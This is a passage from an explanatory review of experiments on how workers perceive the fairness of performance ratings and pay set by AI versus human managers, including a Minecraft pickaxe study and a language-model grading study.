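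People with more social intelligence preferred a manager, perhaps because they expected to make a good impression. Bol and colleagues report that this effect disappears when people work from home. But when they split participants into a higher and a lower half by social intelligence, the difference between the halves was almost as large at home (0.87 points) as in the shared office (0.99).

Experiments at Indiana University also found differences between groups. The university's Kelley School of Business reports that people from underrepresented minorities put in more effort when they expected AI, rather than a manager, to evaluate them. It reports both that white men put in less effort when AI was to evaluate them and that it made little difference to them, so the result for white men is unclear.

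These differences could explain some of the disagreement between studies. Employees who have seen a lot of discrimination and work in a stable business may welcome an AI evaluator that other employees would reject. But stability and equal success only made Bol's participants indifferent, whereas Qin's employees considered AI fairer than the average manager. Experience of real managers may explain the remaining difference.

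### What a language model can grade accurately

People's preference for software that counts things has some basis in fact. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) had GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, rate three kinds of performance. When they asked it which chief executives of large American companies belonged in the bottom fifth for 2024, it put only 0.2% there. Human supervisors also rarely give the lowest rating. The model did better with job applications of deliberately varied quality, especially when it compared five at a time.

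It did best on a task with a correct answer. In an earlier experiment, workers had typed the text from 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages. Supervisors saw the result for one random page and estimated the worker's score on all ten. Rilke and Sliwka gave the model the same information, and its ratings almost exactly followed the formula

$$\text{rating} = 20.2 + 0.525 \times \text{percentage correct on the page}.$$

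A worker who got 80% on that page would receive a rating of about 62. This is sensible because the average worker got 42.5% overall and one good page may be luck. The model's ratings were about 9 points closer to the truth than the supervisors' were. When a bonus depended on the rating, the advantage grew to nearly 13 points because only the supervisors became more generous.

Workers might not appreciate this accuracy. Someone who typed 80% correctly on every page would get the same 62 and feel cheated, even though the formula gives the best estimate from a single page. The supervisors' generosity added almost 10 rating points, or about 19 cents of bonus, so the average worker would have earned less under the more accurate evaluator. An employer could avoid underrating the consistent typist by having the software count all ten pages, at very little cost.

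Rilke and Sliwka didn't ask workers whether the ratings seemed fair, and there is still little field evidence on how fair employees find reviews written by language models. In *The Role of AI in Performance Appraisal*, Pan, Froese and Xue (2025) studied a similar question, satisfaction with appraisals, using three vignette experiments on 1,002 people and a survey of another 321. But a generous review can be satisfying without being fair.

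### Counting cases and judging a call

Two jobs that a call centre might give the same software show why countability could matter for fairness. Suppose that in one month Mara closes 150 simple cases and 50 complex ones, while Tom closes 220 simple ones. A plain count puts Tom ahead, by 220 to 200. If a complex case counts double, Mara's total is

$$150 + 2 \times 50 = 250,$$

and she is ahead. In fact, she beats Tom whenever a complex case counts for more than 1.4 simple ones.

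Mara can check the count against her own list, and if the employer discloses the weight, she can redo the sum. She can also contest the weight with evidence. For example, if complex cases take 18 minutes on average and simple ones take 10, a weight of 1.8 is easier to defend than a weight of 1.

Suppose the software also scores a call from a customer whose refund is a month late. He shouts, Mara interrupts him twice to get the order number, and he hangs up when she says she can't pay him today. The software gives her 62 out of 100.

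| Part of the evaluation | Can Mara check it? | How could she contest it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases closed | Yes, against her own list | By pointing to a missing case |
| Which cases count as closed | Yes, if she knows the rule | By showing that a "reopened" case was a new problem |
| Weight of a complex case | Yes, if the employer discloses it | By comparing handling times |
| Words spoken on the call | Yes, if she can hear the recording | By pointing to a mistake in the transcript |
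| Number of interruptions | Yes, from the recording | By explaining that she needed the order number |
| Whether she sounded patient | No, she can only disagree | By asking someone else to listen |
| How well she handled the customer | No | By describing what the recording leaves out, such as his three earlier calls |

Both the call score and the count mix fact and opinion, but everyone can agree on how to correct a mistake in the count. If one experienced listener gives the call 55 and another gives it 80, Mara can't show that her score of 62 is wrong. She would have the same problem with a supervisor's score, but she could at least ask the supervisor what had sounded impatient and explain about the order number.

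Evaluations are harder to check when there are many of them. The trade publication Reworked describes a company where managers used to review some of the dozens of support tickets that came in each week. AI now analyses every ticket and scores how employees dealt with the customer. An employee could check three scores a month but probably not all of them, so she would need a way to find the few that harmed her most.

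UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment in which letting managers adjust an algorithm's weights helped, but letting them change only the final number did not build trust. Those participants were evaluators, but an employee may feel much the same. If Mara gets the weight of complex cases corrected, next month's count will be right too, but if her supervisor only raises the 62 to 70, the software will mark her down again the next time she has to interrupt someone.

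## Experiments in which AI rated and paid people for real work

Lee's participants had to guess how a fictional call-centre worker would feel about a score from software. Much of the evidence against algorithmic evaluation consists of such guesses. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) argue in *Toward human-centered AI management* that they are probably too pessimistic. People tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will upset them. Those who have never had an AI manager may also rely on news coverage, which is mostly negative. Since it's hard to know how fair a system would feel after six months, they may instead answer an easier question, such as how they feel today about switching to it.

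Case studies of companies that already use AI managers may instead overstate workers' acceptance. They miss workers who have quit, usually lack a comparison group, and tend to cover industries that suit the software. Workers who fear for their jobs may also praise the system because they suspect their employer will see their answers.

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan propose hiring people on online labour markets for small paid tasks and randomly assigning them a human or algorithmic manager.

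### A bonus for taking a test seriously

In one experiment, 504 Mechanical Turk workers took a personality test with 100 questions. They were told that they would get a $1.30 bonus if "an algorithm" or "a researcher" judged that they had taken it seriously. The next day, 363 of them came back for the verdict. Both kinds of verdict were based on the same statistical checks, such as whether someone had given much the same answer to everything. But the researchers reversed the verdict for half the workers, so some conscientious people lost the bonus and some careless ones got it. The researchers later paid the conscientious workers what they were owed.

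About 64% of workers took the test seriously, whether a human or an algorithm judged them. The two groups also reported similar motivation and were about equally willing to do a similar task again. Fairness ratings depended on the verdict, and who gave it had no significant effect. Conscientious workers who wrongly lost the bonus thought this was unfair, but they didn't mind it noticeably more when an algorithm made the decision.

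The paper calls this "AI management", but the algorithm only judged the work and decided on the bonus. Everyone took the same test, so nobody assigned work. The human–algorithm gap for evaluation, $G_{\text{eval}}$, was close to zero, and the task difference, $D$, remains unknown. The experiment could have missed a fairness gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it is very unlikely to have missed one like Lee's, which was nearly ten times as large.

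Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan contrast this result with their survey of 488 people in the UK, 66% of whom disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the contrast as a gap between hypothetical preferences and actual experience. The data don't establish such a gap, because the survey was about replacing managers altogether, the experiment was about one small bonus, and different people took part in each. To find out whether people mispredict their feelings, researchers would have to ask some of the workers before the test how they expected to feel and compare their answers with how they felt afterwards.

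### A pickaxe factory in Minecraft

For *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) recruited 382 players as workers in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. Each worker had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe, which requires working up through simpler tools and materials. The manager's avatar watched. After each round, the manager rated the worker beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid 0, 20 or 50 cents.

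The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of four kinds of manager. Some had a human manager, a fellow player who had been among the first to pass the training. Others had a human manager who saw an AI's recommendation before deciding. A third group had that AI alone, which followed principles people had defined and judged workers by how quickly they advanced towards the pickaxe. The fourth had a different AI, which the researchers had trained on crowdworkers' ratings of gameplay videos.

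Workers had also rated themselves beforehand. The first row of the table shows what they would have earned if every manager had agreed with their self-ratings.

| Who rated the worker | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average wage per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worker | 8% | 61% | 31% | 28 cents |
| Human manager | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human with AI advice | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
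| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| AI trained on video ratings | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |

The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than human managers did, but on average its workers found their evaluations as fair as workers under a human did, and their motivation was not significantly lower. The other AI paid about 60% less, and both perceived fairness and motivation fell. Dong and colleagues conclude that AI can cut wages to some extent without a backlash, and they warn of "silent exploitation".

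However, the rule-based AI was harsh in withholding the top rating, which human managers gave to nearly half of all workers. But it gave the beginner rating to only half as many workers as human managers did, so its workers were less likely to finish a round with nothing. Most workers considered themselves intermediate, and the AI usually rated them that way. It was not significantly more likely than a human manager to rate people below their own assessment.

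Human managers may have been so generous because it cost them nothing. They earned a flat 50 cents a round, and the researchers paid the workers. Rilke and Sliwka's supervisors also became more generous when a bonus depended on their ratings. Nobody established how good a worker had to be to count as advanced, so the 40% could reflect the AI rating too harshly, the humans rating too generously, or both.

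Workers couldn't have known about the difference either, because they couldn't talk to each other and each knew only their own ratings. They therefore couldn't make the comparison that Adams's equity rule depends on. The paper's title describes them as tolerating lower pay, but they didn't know it was lower.

### Is the reaction to an AI's rating muted?

Dong and colleagues attribute the result to a weaker emotional response to ratings from an algorithm. In their account, a low rating from a person can feel like an insult because the person could have chosen to be kinder. The same rating from an algorithm hurts less because people see the algorithm as more objective and don't think it intends anything. Lee made a similar prediction in 2018, but the participants in that study contradicted it.

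The evidence is a difference in how far fairness ratings followed the manager's verdict. The paper's coefficients, which appear to be in standard deviations, give the following increases in perceived fairness, compared with a worker whom the manager rated below their own assessment:

| Manager's rating | Human manager | Rule-based AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the worker's own | +0.72 | +0.31 |
| Higher than the worker's own | +1.30 | +0.61 |

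Workers reacted about half as strongly to the AI's rating as to a human's. When a human gave the rating after seeing the AI's advice, the researchers found that reactions were not significantly weaker. They take this as a sign that it matters who gives the rating. But the estimates for the other two kinds of manager were imprecise, and one was as low as −0.47, about as large as the significant effects.

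The researchers didn't measure workers' feelings about the ratings, so the muted emotion is an inference. The paper presents it as the cause of the results in the abstract, but as "one likely explanation" in the discussion. The reactions of workers under the second AI count against this explanation. They saw the same robot avatar and the same label, "Your manager is an AI program", but the researchers found no clear sign that their reactions were muted.

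A simpler explanation may be that the AI's ratings surprised workers less, which should produce smaller reactions whether a human or an AI gives the ratings. Workers whom the rule-based AI underrated had usually claimed to be advanced and still got 20 cents. A human manager who underrated someone was probably more likely to call them a beginner and pay them nothing. Pleasant surprises were also smaller under the AI, because it almost never raised anyone to advanced. To rule out this explanation, the researchers would have to make human and AI managers give the same ratings.

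One other experiment did ask about feelings. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 Americans to write captions for 20 photographs in November 2024. Participants knew that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would grade the captions, and that the best 30% for each photograph would earn a dollar. When asked how happy a high score from their evaluator made them, people with a human evaluator averaged 4.41 out of 5 and people with ChatGPT averaged 4.09. This fits the idea that praise from an AI means less. However, participants answered straight after the task and the human graders took 54 hours on average, so participants were probably predicting their happiness, which is the weakness the new method was supposed to remove.

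The evaluator also affected how people worked. People evaluated by ChatGPT wrote longer captions in less time than those evaluated by a human, and they pasted text into 20% of their captions, compared with 10% for the other group. Their captions were worse for their length. Overall, ChatGPT graded them lower than the other group's captions, but human graders gave them slightly higher marks, so it isn't clear that an employer would have been worse off.

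For *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2025) put 556 Americans in teams of three to solve a visual puzzle and told them that a human or an AI manager would give the best player an extra 50 pence. There was no manager, and the winner was chosen at random. People who missed the award generally lowered their opinion of the manager, whether human or AI, and ratings fell most for AI managers with a female identity. Among women who thought they had contributed more than their teammates, missing the award lowered ratings of human managers more than ratings of AI managers. This would be expected if people react less strongly to AI managers' decisions, but the researchers did not find the same pattern among men.

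### A bonus rule fixed in advance

At Hamburg University of Technology, Strobel (2025), in *The impact of process automation on performance*, studied a different feature of automated evaluation. Software needs its criteria beforehand, whereas a manager can look at the work and then decide what deserves a bonus. Strobel recruited 508 people on Mechanical Turk and paired each worker with a manager. The worker had 120 points, worth a cent each, and chose how many to give up as "performance". For a performance of $x$, the payoffs were

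$$\text{worker} = 120 - x + B, \qquad \text{manager} = 2x,$$

where the bonus $B$ was 120 points if $x$ reached a threshold and zero otherwise. The manager set the threshold either after seeing $x$ or, in the automated version, before. The bonus cost the manager nothing.

Of the workers, 84% considered the ordinary process fair and 81% considered the automated one fair. That difference could easily be chance, though with samples this small the true difference could still be as large as 12 percentage points. Trust didn't differ significantly either, but Strobel measured it by asking whether workers thought they would get the bonus, which is closer to a measure of optimism.

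Workers nevertheless gave up less under the automated process, about 51 points on average compared with 62. They expected a threshold of about 46 points when the manager had to set it in advance and 57 when the manager could wait. Both differences are almost exactly 11 points, so workers seem to have given up less simply because they expected a lower threshold. They were mistaken, because managers set similar thresholds in both versions.

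Performance fell by a sixth, but an employer who surveyed these workers about fairness would not have noticed a problem. Announcing the threshold might have prevented the fall. However, the experiment provides little evidence about being judged by a machine, because a person set the threshold in both versions. The workers also chose a number instead of doing any work, as Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) point out in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*.

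Their own experiment used a real but tedious task. In Vienna, 244 people, nearly all students, moved sliders on a screen to an exact midpoint. In some rounds they earned nothing unless they placed a minimum number of sliders correctly. Either an algorithm or the person who profited from their work decided whether to impose this minimum.

When a person imposed the minimum, people worked harder but were less likely to entrust that person with any money in a later game. When an algorithm imposed it, neither effect appeared. This is better evidence that people react less to algorithms than the Minecraft ratings are, because the demand was the same in both cases and the experiment measured what people did. The result also suggests that an employer who automates such demands may avoid the resentment but lose the extra effort. However, the algorithm chose at random and did not judge anyone's work.

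### Volunteers who still found AI less fair a week later

If vignettes exaggerate the dislike of AI because readers lack experience with it, that dislike should lessen with experience. *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (Abel, Dawi and colleagues, 2026) tested how 1,491 Americans responded to evaluation by AI after they had volunteered to write a fundraising message for a food bank. Either an AI or a group of people would evaluate each message, and some volunteers also got performance pay. About a week later, the volunteers learned whether their message had scored above or below the median.

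Volunteers rated the evaluation from 0 to 10 both times. The table shows how much higher they rated evaluation by people than by AI.

| Human–algorithm gap | Before feedback | A week later, after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, without performance pay | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Fairness, with performance pay | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Ability to identify good messages, without performance pay | 1.11 | 0.57 |
| Ability to identify good messages, with performance pay | 1.07 | 0.55 |

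After a week, doubts about the AI's ability had halved, but the fairness gap had hardly changed, and favorable feedback didn't close it. The volunteers had received only one round of feedback, and some didn't return for the second survey, but the result suggests that if the software improves, people might gain confidence in it sooner than they come to see it as fair.

Among the half of volunteers who cared less about food shortages, those with an AI evaluator also spent 12% to 14% less time (36 to 40 seconds) on their message than those with a human evaluator. The more committed half worked just as long for either. Telling volunteers that the AI would look for sympathetic and relatable writing, as a person might, didn't help.

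These results may be compatible with the Minecraft experiment, though they seem to contradict it. Without performance pay, the fairness gap was about a third of a standard deviation, roughly a seventh of the gap in Lee's study. The Minecraft experiment could have missed a gap of about this size, since its 95% confidence interval for the fairness difference between the rule-based AI and human managers runs from −0.33 to 0.33. The tasks also differ in the way Lee's skill explanation would predict, because judging whether a message will move people to donate takes some feeling for people, while anyone can time a player's progress towards a pickaxe.

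### What tolerance means in a short job

People more easily accept being rated and paid by an AI when little is at stake. The Minecraft players received $7.80 for taking part, whatever their ratings. Over three rounds, a worker under the rule-based AI earned about 33 cents less than one under a human, which is 40% of the wages but only 4% of the total payment. A low rating had no consequences after the session. In a call centre, by contrast, an agent's score may affect her promotion and her reputation with colleagues, and she will eventually learn what those colleagues earn.

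Employees in Qin and colleagues' field experiment considered AI fairer than the average manager, even though their careers were at stake.

Some workers who quietly accept the AI may approve of it, while others may expect so little from a machine that a mediocre rating doesn't disappoint them. Mechanical Turk workers, who depend on strangers to approve their work, may have stopped expecting explanations from anyone. Resignation would probably lower motivation eventually, but 40 minutes in Minecraft may be too short for that.

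Letting workers choose their manager would reveal more about their acceptance of the AI than asking them for ratings. After the second round, the researchers could tell half of the workers what people under the other kind of manager earn, then let everyone pay a few cents to switch for the third round. If only the informed workers left the AI, not knowing what others earned would explain most of the tolerance. If few of the informed workers left, it would be more plausible that they approved of the AI or believed its lower ratings were accurate. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked their workers whether they would accept a similar task under either kind of manager, but the workers did not have to act on their answers.

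### A matching experiment on assignment

None of these experiments varied who assigned the work. An experiment in a Minecraft factory could do so fairly easily if it had jobs of unequal appeal, such as digging for iron in a dark cave and cutting wood in the sun. The experimenters would separately vary whether a human or an AI assigned the jobs and whether a human or an AI rated the results. Each worker would judge the fairness of both decisions.

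The decisions would have to be the same whether a person or an algorithm appeared to make them, as they were in the Alibaba warehouse. An unlucky assignment should also cost a worker as much as a low rating, say 20 cents. Otherwise, workers might resent one decision more just because they lost more money. Workers should also be able to talk to each other, since complaints about who gets the cave usually begin when workers compare assignments.

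Such an experiment would need more people than Dong and colleagues had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a task difference of 0.3 standard deviations, about the size of the fairness gap among Abel's volunteers, it would need roughly

$$N = 8 \times \left(\frac{2.8}{0.3}\right)^2 \approx 700$$

workers. The 2.8 is the number of standard errors that gives this chance at the usual 5% significance level. If each worker judged only one of the two decisions, the number would double to about 1,400.
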